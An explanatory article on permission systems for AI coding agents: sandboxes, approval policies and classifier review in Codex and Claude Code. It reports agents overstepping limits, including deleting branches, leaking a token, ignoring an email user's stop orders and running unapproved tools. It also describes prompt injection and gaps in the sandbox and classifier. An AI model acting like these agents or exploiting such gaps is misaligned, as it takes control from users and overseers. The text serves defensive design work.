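# Sandbox limits and human approval in AI agent permissions

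## What an agent's permissions have to settle

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. It can run commands, edit files and call online services, so its errors can change things outside the conversation. An agent's permissions determine which of those actions take effect, using two separate controls. A sandbox is a set of technical limits, outside the model, on the files, networks and processes an action can reach. An approval policy determines which actions a reviewer, either a person or a second model, must approve before they run. Most public information about both controls concerns coding agents, mainly OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

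### The agent loop

The model only produces text, and ordinary software around it, called the harness, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request and some supporting material and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer to the user, which ends the cycle, or a tool call, which is one proposed action, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

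An action the model proposes has no effect until the harness runs it. The harness can run the action as proposed, run it inside limits, hold it for a reviewer or refuse it.

The loop also has a weakness, because whatever a tool returns goes into the same prompt as the user's instructions. Codex gives each message in the prompt a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority), but a role only indicates how much weight the model should give the message. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, treats the mixing of instructions and data as unavoidable. The prompt also has a maximum length, so when a conversation passes a set threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute, a step known as compaction.

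### Two questions and five actions

UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* reduce every permission system to two questions: what can the agent touch, and when must it ask? OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* divides the controls in Codex the same way, into what the agent can technically do and when it must stop for the user. The first question is about technical access, which is what an action can reach if the agent attempts it, whether or not anyone wants it done. The second depends on authorization, which is what the user or organization has allowed.

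Suppose a developer tells an agent to fix a failing test. In the course of the work the agent proposes to:

1. read the repository, the folder that holds the project's code and its history;
2. edit a source file in that folder;
3. download a package, a ready-made piece of software, from the internet;
4. push the change to the shared main branch, the version the rest of the team builds on;
5. delete rows in a production database, the one that holds live records.

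Any of these might help make the test pass. The request clearly authorizes the reading and the editing. The download is arguable, because many fixes need a new package, but a package runs somebody else's code on the developer's machine. The push affects colleagues who weren't part of the conversation, and "fix the test" hardly seems to cover deleting live data.

Technical access does not follow these distinctions. If the developer's laptop holds a saved database password and the agent runs there without a sandbox, the agent can delete the rows about as easily as it can read a file. Conversely, even if the developer asks for the package by name, the download will fail in a sandbox with no network connection.

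Existing products differ in which actions they allow without approval. In its standard preset, Codex reads and edits files and runs commands in the working folder without asking, but requests approval for commands that need the network. The download and the push would therefore both need approval because they use the network, and so would the deletion if the database is on another machine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes finer-grained defaults for a mode in which a second model replaces the human reviewer. These defaults allow reads and edits inside the project, installation of packages the project already declares as dependencies, and pushes to the branch the agent is working on, but they block pushes straight to main.

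### Why an agent might take a harmful action

Anthropic gives four reasons:

- Overeagerness: the model works toward the user's goal but goes past what the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it happened to find.
- Honest mistake: the model misjudges the blast radius (how many people, systems or records an action can harm) and takes a shared resource for a test copy.
- Prompt injection: someone has planted instructions in material the agent reads, and they redirect it to the attacker's task.
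- Misaligned goals: the model pursues an aim of its own.

Each of these could lead to the deletion in the example. The model might delete old rows because they make the test fail, or because it mistakes the production database for a practice one. A text file inside the downloaded package might contain an instruction to delete the rows, or the model might have some purpose nobody gave it. The harness receives the same tool call in every case. This makes the problem a little easier, because the harness can stop the action without first working out the motive. Anthropic's approach is to block the action in all four cases.

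The evidence for the four is uneven. Anthropic's published examples from its internal log of agent misbehavior include an agent that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. Anthropic attributes all of them to overeagerness. It does not say how many entries the log has or how many sessions they came from, so readers can't tell from these examples how often such failures occur.

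Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see misaligned goals in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for them. It wrote this before the summer of 2026, when agents running Anthropic and OpenAI models broke into outside organizations. Michael and Roesner cite reports of both cases among the dangers of agents. A break-in alone doesn't show that a model had goals of its own, since overeagerness could also cause one. But most permission research has not planned for misaligned goals. All but one of the 21 systems in the survey assume that the agent and its provider are benign, and the exception protects users' data from the provider. Six of the 21 define no threat model.

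### Principles from 1975

Engineers faced an earlier version of this problem when people began sharing computers. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives eight design principles for keeping programs and users within their authority, four of which apply directly to agents.

Least privilege means that every program and every user should have only the privileges needed to complete the job. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. An agent that is fixing a test doesn't need a production password, and if it doesn't have one, mistaking the production database for the test database does no harm.

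The principle of fail-safe defaults is to start from no access and list what to permit, instead of starting from full access and listing what to forbid. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that an error in a list of permissions tends to refuse something legitimate, which somebody soon complains about, while an error in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Codex follows the principle by leaving the network off until the user turns it on. The instructor behind the UT Austin slides does the opposite on his own laptop, where he approves every shell command in advance and relies on about twenty deny rules to catch the classic disasters. He warns students not to start with this setup, because a deny list blocks only the commands that match its rules.

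Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder called this the primary underpinning of a protection system, and they were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security practice while complete mediation had failed to thrive. Agents illustrate why the principle is hard to follow. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the command-line tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from MCP servers, add-on programs that connect an agent to other services, have to supply their own safeguards. OpenAI requires approval for destructive calls to these tools, but it identifies them by a label that the tool carries, so the check can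 miss a destructive call if the label is missing or wrong.

Separation of privilege means that a lock with two keys, held by different people, is safer than a lock with one, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples are the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only on the command of two people. When an agent proposes a push to the main branch, a reviewer's approval is the second key. The glossary in their 1975 paper defines a similar idea, the "prescript", as a rule that people must follow before they get access, which creates an opening for human judgment about whether the access is needed.

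Least privilege fits agents imperfectly because it depends on somebody knowing what the job requires. With an agent, nobody quite knows that at the outset, since the model chooses its steps as it goes. Michael and Roesner list nondeterminism and an arbitrary range of possible actions among the reasons agents are harder to govern than older software. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated part of this problem when they warned that a protection system becomes much more complex once running programs can themselves request changes in access. An agent makes such a request when it asks for network access in the middle of a task.

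### From one dial to two settings

The first public version of Codex handled both questions with a single control, which had three settings according to OpenAI's introductory documentation from April 2025. In "suggest", the default, the agent could read any file in the repository but had to ask before every edit and every command. In "auto-edit", it could edit files without asking but still had to ask before running commands. In "full-auto", it could do both without asking, but commands ran with the network off and were confined to the working folder and temporary files.

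Developers could not choose a setting that let the agent work freely in the folder but required it to ask before downloading a package. OpenAI listed nothing in full-auto that still required approval, and it described network access for selected commands as a future feature.

*Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how later versions split the single setting into a sandbox setting and an approval policy. The sandbox can be read-only, allow writes within the workspace, or have no restrictions. The approval policy can require the agent to ask before anything beyond known-safe reads, ask when an action would go past the sandbox, or never ask. These options make nine combinations, some of which the old setting could not express. For automated runs, OpenAI suggests read-only access with no approval prompts, which lets the agent inspect the code without anyone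 at the keyboard.

The old names do not match the newer settings exactly. Vaughan equates auto-edit with workspace access and asking only when the agent needs to go outside the sandbox, but the original auto-edit asked before every command. He equates the full-auto preset with never asking, but the later command-line option of the same name does ask when the agent needs to exceed its limits. A developer therefore could not tell from the name "full-auto" alone whether an agent would stop for approval. OpenAI now keeps the option only for compatibility and prints a warning when someone uses it.

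### Instructions and enforcement

Telling the model to ask before deleting anything does not enforce a limit on what it can delete. Bolin describes a message in the Codex prompt that explains the sandbox to the model, with instructions on when to ask for permission, but the message does not create the sandbox. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation for Claude Code. Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules, while instructions in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md, a project's file of standing guidance, affect only what the model tries to do.

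An instruction is text in the prompt, and it influences the agent's next tool call along with everything else there. Unless someone has also written a rule into the harness, nothing checks the call against the instruction before the call runs. If the instruction forbids deleting, the model may read "deleting" narrowly and overwrite a table instead. A planted instruction may contradict the original one, or the original may drop out of the prompt.

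Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, reported a case of the last kind. She had connected an OpenClaw agent to her email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his weblog, the agent lost the instruction during compaction. Screenshots show her telling it to stop several times over three minutes while it kept issuing commands. Yue diagnosed the cause herself and was not certain of all of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find and might have missed one. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent "reportedly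 tried" to delete the emails.

Either control would have worked regardless of the cause. A login without the right to delete would have blocked deletion, and a harness that paused every delete command would have kept it paused until she answered. Compaction could not have removed either control, because neither depends on text in the prompt.

Instructions can still reduce how often an agent attempts something it should not, and they can express wishes that are hard to turn into a technical rule, such as leaving unrelated code alone. But Michael and Roesner classify permission systems by how they enforce their policies, and they put reliance on an agent's best-effort compliance under "None".

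They also found that a permission setting may not be enforced even when it appears to be. In their tests of the Claude chatbot in May and June 2026, a tool set to "Needs approval" sometimes ran without prompting the user. In one case the chatbot created an email draft this way, and when they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request.

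## How a sandbox limits what an agent can do

A program has to go through the operating system to write a file or open a network connection, and the operating system can refuse. The sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code depend on this. The harness sets limits before a command starts, and the operating system then applies them to everything the command does.

### One command from launch to refusal

Suppose the agent fixing a failing test proposes to run the project's tests. Without a sandbox, the command would have all the user's permissions. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, the OpenAI engineer Wiesen describes a sandbox in which the operating system launches a command with reduced permissions and applies the same limits to every process that descends from it.

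This inheritance matters because a test command usually starts other programs, which may include a compiler, a local web server and several scripts from the project folder. The harness gets no list of them beforehand. Suppose one script tries to add a line to the startup file that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. That file is in the developer's home folder, outside the folders the sandbox allows the script to change, so the operating system blocks the change and returns an error, regardless of the command's purpose or who wrote the script. If the script tries to upload something, the connection fails too. The harness appends the error to the prompt, and the model may then request approval for the blocked access.

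A check inside the harness can't limit an agent the way a sandbox does. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from the company's AI red team (staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses), explains that an application can inspect a tool call before it runs but can't track what happens once the command starts other processes. For example, a request to run the tests looks harmless when inspected. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the operating system's boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

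### What enforces the limits

On a Mac, both products use Seatbelt, a sandboxing system that comes with macOS. Codex generates a profile that matches the user's settings and runs the command under it, and macOS blocks anything the profile does not allow.

On Linux, Bubblewrap and seccomp enforce the sandbox's limits. Bubblewrap gives a command a restricted view of the machine. Codex uses it to present the whole disk as read-only, then make some folders writable, and finally make certain protected subfolders read-only again. Bubblewrap can also cut the command off from the network. Seccomp filters system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system's kernel. Codex uses it to restrict network access further. Claude Code can optionally use it to block Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. Some of these sockets lead to services with far more access than the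 sandbox allows.

Many tasks need only some network access. For these, both products can send a command's traffic through a proxy, a relay outside the sandbox that checks each requested host against a list. In Codex, a rule that denies a host overrides a rule that allows it, and addresses on the local machine or a private network stay blocked by default. A user who turns on the network in a Codex profile without adding domain rules gives commands full network access. Claude Code starts with no allowed hosts and prompts the user the first time a command needs a new one. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI allows the destinations it expects, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

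Claude Code's built-in proxy checks only the host name and does not read encrypted traffic. Anthropic therefore warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leave the sandbox.

Windows had no ready equivalent that Codex could use. Wiesen's team considered Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual desktop, but the agent needed to work on the developer's actual files and tools, and the home edition of Windows doesn't include it. The team's first prototype handled files well, allowing a write only if both the user's account and a special sandbox identity had permission. Its network limits were much weaker, consisting mostly of environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts) that directed traffic to a dead address. Ordinary tools followed these settings, but a program that ignored them could still connect, and Wiesen judged the protection "only advisory".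 The current version runs the agent's commands under a separate user account and has Windows Firewall block that account's outbound traffic. This requires administrator rights during setup, which the team had hoped to avoid.

Products also differ in what happens when a sandbox can't start. If the operating system can't enforce the chosen policy, Codex refuses to run the command. Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, though an administrator can make it refuse to start. GitLab, a code-hosting company whose agents use Anthropic's open-source sandbox software, has a similar default. A job that lacks the privileges the sandbox needs logs a warning and runs without it. GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes such jobs fail instead. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults favors refusal, because a developer will soon notice that a command didn't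 run but may never read a warning in a log.

### The Codex workspace defaults

OpenAI's older documents call the three Codex sandbox settings "sandbox modes". The newer term is "permission profile", and the built-in profiles are `:read-only`, `:workspace` (formerly workspace-write) and `:danger-full-access`. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, a profile combines file rules and network rules under one name, and users can write their own. Profiles are still in beta and do not combine with the older settings. If any configuration file that Codex loads still sets a sandbox mode, Codex normally uses that mode instead of the profile. A forgotten line in another configuration file could therefore keep a developer's strict profile from taking effect.

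The `:workspace` profile is the one meant for ordinary editing. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the reasons for its defaults.

Commands can write inside the workspace, normally the project folder, so the agent can edit source code without asking permission for every change. They can also write to the system's temporary folders.

The .git and .codex folders inside the project stay read-only. Git, the program that records the project's history, stores its data in .git. That folder also holds any hooks, which are scripts Git runs automatically at events such as a commit. If an agent could write a hook, its code would run outside the sandbox the next time the developer used Git. The .codex folder can hold project settings for Codex, including the sandbox and approval settings, so an agent that could edit it might loosen its own limits for a later session. These limits also prevent an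 agent from making commits, because Git stores them in .git. Anthropic's Claude Code protects less of .git in one common setup, a linked worktree (an additional working copy of a repository). Its sandbox lets commands write to the shared .git folder so that commits work, but still denies changes to the hooks and the configuration file.

Reading is much less restricted. By default, commands in Codex can read almost anything the user can, because compilers and build tools depend on libraries and configuration outside the project. OpenAI expects that a narrower limit would break many ordinary workflows, but acknowledges that this default leaves sensitive files readable, such as configuration files that contain API keys (passwords for online services). Claude Code has a similar default, which allows commands to read the folders where developers usually keep their login keys and cloud credentials.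 Users of either product can block reads of particular files. Codex users can also write a profile that blocks reads of everything on the disk except the project and a minimal set of system paths.

The network is off, so commands can't directly upload anything, including sensitive data that a command has read. This also blocks legitimate package downloads. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex therefore installs what the project needs in a setup phase, which can use the network and any configured secrets. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

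The broad read access is tolerable mainly because the network is off. A developer who opens the network without restricting read access gives up most of that protection. Anthropic makes the same point about its own sandbox and adds that an agent with unrestricted write access could alter system files to regain network access. Neither limit keeps file contents from the model provider, since whatever Claude reads goes to Anthropic or another configured provider, with or without a sandbox.

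OpenAI could have avoided some of these compromises by running the agent in a container or virtual machine, a separate environment with its own files. It instead restricted commands in the developer's existing environment because heavily customized laptop setups take work to reproduce elsewhere and some tools run only on the original machine.

### What runs outside the boundary

Claude Code's sandboxed shell covers the commands the agent runs and their child processes. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* lists what it leaves out:

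- Built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run inside Claude Code itself, under its permission rules.
- MCP servers run on the developer's machine with no sandbox.
- Claude Code's own hooks, commands that a user has set to run at certain points in a session, also run there with no sandbox.

The gap for the built-in tools is the least worrying, because these tools do not start arbitrary programs. The harness can check which file the model wants to edit and apply a rule to it. An MCP server is a separate program, and the rule that lets the agent call it does not restrict what the server does afterwards.

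Users also deliberately let some commands run outside the sandbox. Docker, a common tool for running containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests adding it to a list of commands that run outside it. An organization can centrally require the sandbox and lock its network rules, but it can't stop a developer from adding more commands to that list.

Anthropic considers the sandboxed shell alone insufficient for fully unattended work. For such work, it recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside an isolation boundary, which also covers the file tools, MCP servers and hooks. The options include a container and Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which applies the same operating-system limits to the entire program. A dedicated virtual machine gives the strongest separation because it has its own kernel.

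Codex also leaves MCP servers outside its sandbox. They follow separate controls, as do connected apps, browser control and any escalation a reviewer has approved.

### Credentials on remote services

Even a sandbox with no gaps acts only on the machine where the agent runs. Suppose the developer has allowed connections to the production database because some of the tests read from it. Requests to read rows and requests to delete them go over the same permitted connection, and the database server decides whether to carry them out based on what the agent's credential allows. A deletion fails if the agent has the password for a read-only account and succeeds if it has an administrator's password.

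A developer may not realize which credentials an agent can access. In Claude Code, sandboxed commands inherit environment variables by default, including any credentials stored in them. Anthropic provides a setting that removes its own and cloud providers' credentials from the variables these commands inherit.

One solution is to keep the credential outside the sandbox. Cloudflare's *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA*, a product announcement, describes a service that adds credentials to requests at the network layer, so the agent can use a private service without holding the credential. Willison describes sandbox servers with a similar mechanism. This prevents the agent from leaking the credential, but the agent can still send a delete request if the credential permits deletion.

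Limiting how an agent uses a credential requires checking its requests or narrowing the credential. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes both for the web version of Claude Code. Inside the sandbox, Git has only a restricted credential that works with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks each Git operation, for instance that a push goes only to the branch configured for the session, before attaching the real token and forwarding the request to GitHub. A push to main would fail at the proxy unless main were the configured branch, even if the developer's own token allowed it.

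### Harm that remains possible inside

A sandboxed agent can still damage anything the sandbox lets it change. Write access to the project also lets it delete files there. The read-only .git folder should preserve committed work, but it doesn't protect changes made since the last commit.

OpenAI gives a less obvious example. Many projects contain a local copy of Prettier, a program that formats code, in a folder of downloaded packages. An agent could insert malicious code into that copy without leaving the workspace. Git often ignores the package folder, so the change might not appear when the developer lists modified files. If the developer's editor runs Prettier on every save, saving any file would run the malicious code outside the sandbox with the developer's full permissions.

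The sandbox enforces its rules correctly throughout this example, but it governs only the agent's processes, and the files they leave behind can later run in someone else's process. OpenAI therefore advises treating writes to scripts, build steps and shared folders as sensitive, and Anthropic recommends reviewing the writable paths after an unattended run. OpenAI also relies on training the model to use its access as the user intends, but nothing enforces that behavior.

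### NVIDIA's list of controls

NVIDIA's red team lists three mandatory controls and six recommended ones, based on its experience with attacks. Its main concern is prompt injection.

| Control | Status | Purpose |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Block network connections except to known-good destinations | Mandatory | Prevent data theft and remote control of the machine |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Prevent the agent from planting code that runs later or outside the sandbox |
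| Block writes to configuration files, wherever they are | Mandatory | Protect hooks, skills and MCP settings, which often run outside the sandbox |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Hide secrets and make the machine harder to explore |
| Sandbox the whole code editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Cover hooks, MCP startup scripts and other tools |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel through virtualization | Recommended | Limit the damage from flaws in the host's kernel |
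| Require approval for every instance of an exception | Recommended | Keep one approval from covering later actions |
| Supply secrets by injection | Recommended | Keep credentials out of the agent's environment |
| Manage the sandbox's lifetime | Recommended | Stop code and secrets from accumulating in it |

The Codex workspace profile meets the first control, the second except for the temporary folders, and the third only in part. For the third, NVIDIA wants every application's configuration files protected, even inside the project, so that a user must edit them by hand and cannot approve an agent's change. Codex protects the .git, .codex and .agents folders, but an agent can still change other tools' settings in the project unless the user adds a rule. Both Codex and Claude Code depart from the fourth control by default, for the compatibility reasons OpenAI gives.

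Sandboxing the whole editor comes closest to solving the Prettier problem, because the altered formatter would then run inside the sandbox too. But the developer's own tools would also have to work under the agent's restrictions, which is probably why NVIDIA recommends this approach without requiring it.

### The 84% figure and the remaining risk

Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. A reduction this large is plausible because the sandbox boundary replaces individual approval of most commands. But Anthropic does not give the number of users, the kinds of task or the period the figure covers. The figure also counts only prompts, so it can't show whether sandboxing reduced damaging actions.

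Anthropic's documentation warns that the sandbox is "not a complete isolation boundary" and that an agent with network access can still leak what it can read. This seems better founded than the 2025 announcement's claim that sandboxing ensures even a successful prompt injection "is fully isolated", because the sandbox has gaps in coverage and an agent can still do harm within its limits. Sandboxes have also failed in practice. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI Codex, due falle nella sandbox* reported in 2026 that two flaws, since fixed, let researchers run commands outside the Codex sandbox without approval.

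## How an approval gate decides when an agent must stop

An approval gate can stop a harmful action that stays within the sandbox's limits, such as deleting rows over a database connection the developer has allowed, because the harness holds the action until a reviewer approves or rejects it. Many tool calls never reach a reviewer. The harness first checks each call against written rules and a general setting, and it involves a reviewer only if these require approval or don't settle whether the call is allowed.

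### The order of the checks

Anthropic documents the order for Claude Code and for its Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents on the same harness. In outline:

```text
the model proposes a tool call

if a hook or a deny rule refuses it       -> refuse
else if an ask rule matches it            -> review
else if the permission mode allows it     -> run
else if an allow rule matches it          -> run
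else                                      -> review

review:
    the reviewer says yes                 -> run
    the reviewer says no                  -> refuse
    nobody can answer, or review fails    -> refuse

send the result or the refusal back to the model
```

The hooks here are the user's own scripts, which run before a tool call and can refuse it. Deny, ask and allow rules each name a tool or a pattern of commands. The permission mode applies to the whole session, and one such mode accepts all file edits in the project.

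The first step that matches decides the call, and a specific rule gets no priority over a general one. If one rule denies every `aws` command (these control Amazon's cloud services) and another allows an `aws` command that only lists stored files, Claude Code still refuses the listing, according to Anthropic. A hook's approval can't override a deny rule either, although a mod, a type of installed extension, can approve some calls that a deny rule matches. Claude Code checks the mode before the allow rules, but that order seldom matters because both can only let a call through.

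For the agent that is fixing a failing test, the developer has written a deny rule for the production database's command-line client, an ask rule for `git push` and an allow rule for the project's test command. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks about most actions. It reads files and runs the tests without asking, but it asks before editing the source file, downloading the package or pushing, and it refuses the call to the database client without asking. If the developer switches to the most permissive mode, Claude Code edits the file and downloads the package without asking, but it still asks before pushing and still refuses the call to the database client.

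These rules work on the text of a command, which limits what they can guarantee. Anthropic says a deny or ask rule for a shell command covers the form Claude usually writes, and recommends the sandbox for any restriction that must hold however the agent writes the command. When a line joins several commands, Claude Code requires permission for each one, and a deny rule that matches any of them blocks the whole line. If Claude Code can't fully parse a command, it asks for approval instead of assuming the command is read-only. It always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters.

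Codex ranks its command rules the same way. A rule can forbid a command, prompt for approval or allow it, and the most restrictive matching rule applies, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (Crosley, 2026). But a command allowed by a rule runs outside the sandbox without a prompt, so a broad allow rule widens the agent's technical access as well as removing the approval prompt.

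### What the agent gets back

If the user approves a call, the harness runs it and returns the output to the model. If the user refuses a call in Claude Code and adds a comment, Anthropic explains, the model receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and continues working. For example, a developer might refuse a push and add "open a pull request instead", which gives the agent something to do next. If the user refuses without a comment, Claude Code stops the turn and waits for the user. The user can also attach a comment to an approval, which the model receives after the result.

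A deny rule that names a whole tool can also prevent the request from arising, because Claude Code removes that tool from the model's context. A rule that denies only some uses of a tool leaves it in the context and blocks matching calls when the model attempts them.

### Codex's approval policies

Codex currently has three approval policies. Under one, `on-request`, part of its standard preset, Codex runs commands freely inside the sandbox and asks for approval when an action needs to go beyond it. Under another, `never`, it doesn't ask for approval.

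The `granular` policy divides requests into five categories and lets the user choose, for each category, whether Codex sends requests to a reviewer or rejects them automatically. OpenAI lists the categories as exits from the sandbox, commands that match a prompt rule, prompts from MCP servers, the agent's requests for additional permissions, and scripts from skills (packaged instructions for particular tasks). A developer could answer requests to leave the sandbox and have Codex reject all prompts from MCP servers.

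Until August 2026, Codex also had a stricter policy, `untrusted`. Under it, Codex automatically ran only read-only commands known to be safe and asked for approval before running any command that could change something, even if the sandbox would have contained the change. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) describes the policy as a second layer of protection for repositories that the user had not declared safe. OpenAI retired it in version 0.149.0, released on 20 August, but its documentation page still listed the policy several days later. Crosley tested the next version and found that Codex refuses to start a session if `untrusted` is still in the configuration.

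Crosley recommends `on-request` as the replacement but notes that it is less strict in a writable workspace, because Codex no longer asks for approval before running commands inside the sandbox. To restore those requests, a developer can write prompt rules for particular commands or mark the project itself as untrusted, which is a separate setting with a confusingly similar name. In an untrusted project, Codex requests approval for every command that no rule explicitly allows.

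### Why "never ask" adds no access

According to OpenAI, Codex's `never` approval policy works with every sandbox setting, and Codex does what it can within the limits the user has set. The policy stops Codex from asking for approval but doesn't change those limits.

With the network off and the policy set to `on-request`, the agent can ask to run the package download outside the sandbox, and the download goes ahead if the reviewer agrees. With the policy set to `never`, the agent has no one to ask, so the download fails. The model then has to find another solution, perhaps a version of the package already on the machine, or report that it couldn't finish. Inside a strict sandbox, `never` is therefore the more restrictive choice.

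The policy has a bad reputation mainly because people combine it with unrestricted access. OpenAI recommends against using the option nicknamed `--yolo`, which turns off both the sandbox and approvals. It lets the agent reach everything the user can, but only because it turns off the sandbox.

### Claude Code's permission modes

Claude Code has six modes. The table gives their usual behavior before any rules the user has added, as Anthropic documents it.

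| Mode | Runs without a prompt | Other actions |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Manual (`default` in settings files) | File reads in the project and read-only shell commands | The user decides |
| `acceptEdits` | The same, plus file edits and common file commands in the working folder | The user decides |
| `plan` | Reading and research | Source edits wait until the user approves a plan; a classifier or the user reviews other shell commands |
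| `auto` | Reads, and edits in the working folder | A classifier decides |
| `dontAsk` | The same as Manual | Claude Code refuses them |
| `bypassPermissions` | Nearly everything | A few, such as deleting the home folder, still bring a prompt or a refusal |

Neither `dontAsk` nor `bypassPermissions` normally asks the user anything. If the agent proposes to push and no rule mentions pushing, `dontAsk` blocks the push, while `bypassPermissions` allows it. Anthropic intends `dontAsk` for automated jobs in which somebody has listed the permitted actions beforehand. It recommends `bypassPermissions` only in isolated environments, such as a container without internet access. Deny and ask rules still apply in `bypassPermissions`, but allow rules have no effect because the mode already allows almost everything else.

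Despite its name, `acceptEdits` mode also approves file commands such as `rm`, so an agent in this mode can delete a source file in the working folder without an approval prompt.

Claude Code usually enforces plan mode's restriction on editing. But in a terminal session that the user started with `bypassPermissions` available, it only instructs the model to plan without editing, and still runs any edit the model attempts.

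If a project's settings file sets the permission mode to `auto` or `bypassPermissions`, the loosest modes, Claude Code ignores the setting. Otherwise a developer who downloaded a stranger's repository could start a session with permissions the stranger had picked.

### What auto mode shows its classifier

In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. It receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls apart from simple lookups, and the project's CLAUDE.md guidance. Claude Code removes everything the agent has written in its own words and all tool results.

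Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. An agent about to delete a branch might write, perhaps mistakenly, that the branch is certainly its own or that the user implicitly agreed earlier. Without the prose, the classifier has to evaluate the deletion against what the user said.

Tool results are removed from the classifier's input for a different reason, since planted instructions enter the conversation through them. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's secrets to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries. The classifier sees only a call that would send secrets to an outside address the user never mentioned, which is enough for it to block the call. A separate check on Anthropic's servers scans tool results and adds a warning for the agent when something looks like a planted instruction.

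The classifier doesn't see the agent's messages or the tool results, so if the agent proposes to cancel a computing job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic accepted this limitation after trying the alternatives. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, possibly because the agent's framing influenced it. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it let the fewest dangerous actions through but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

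Anthropic has since given the classifier some context from a source the agent doesn't control. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work can run, Claude Code itself checks Git for any such work and passes the result to the classifier.

### How the classifier decides

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, answers yes or no in a single token. If the filter allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and that second answer decides. Most actions pass the filter, so Anthropic runs the slower reasoning only occasionally. The second stage allows many harmless actions that the filter would have blocked, but also a few dangerous ones.

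In both stages, the classifier compares the action with a list of things to block and a list of exceptions, in that order, then checks whether the user authorized it. Anthropic instructs it to read authorization narrowly. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not authorize a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an order. The classifier must also judge what a command would do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the script's contents matter more than the harmless-looking command that starts it.

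A user can also forbid something in conversation. If the developer says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow, and the agent can't lift the ban by deciding that a condition has been met. But the ban exists only in the transcript, and Anthropic warns that compaction can remove it. Summer Yue believed that her instruction to the email agent was lost this way. Compaction can't remove a deny rule. An ask rule requires a person to approve particular actions while the classifier handles the rest. A developer may want one of these rules for the push to main, which auto mode blocked when Anthropic first described the mode but now allows by default.

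Allow rules still take effect before the classifier, so a broad rule can let dangerous actions skip it. Many users have allowed every Python command to avoid prompts, and a Python command can do almost anything. Claude Code therefore suspends such broad rules during auto mode and restores them afterwards. Narrow rules, such as one for the project's test command, remain active.

When an agent hands part of its work to a second agent, the classifier checks the assignment first. The second agent treats the assignment as a user's request, so without this check, a task that the first agent made up would look fully authorized from then on. The classifier also reviews the second agent's actions as they happen, and again when that agent reports back. If the last review finds a problem, Claude Code delivers the report with a warning.

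### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released its own model reviewer in April 2026. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox and approval policy stay the same, but a second Codex agent approves or denies each request that would have gone to the user and gives a reason. If the policy is `never`, the reviewer isn't used, because Codex makes no requests.

Switching from Manual mode to Auto mode in Claude Code changes both the reviewer and which actions are reviewed. Edits in the working folder no longer prompt the developer, and the classifier doesn't review them either. Switching to Auto-review changes the reviewer but not which actions need approval.

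OpenAI's phrase describes the settings accurately, but it's easy to read too much into it. The reviewer can't change the sandbox's limits, but it can approve any number of requests to run commands outside them. Each approved command runs with access that the sandbox would have denied, without a person having seen it.

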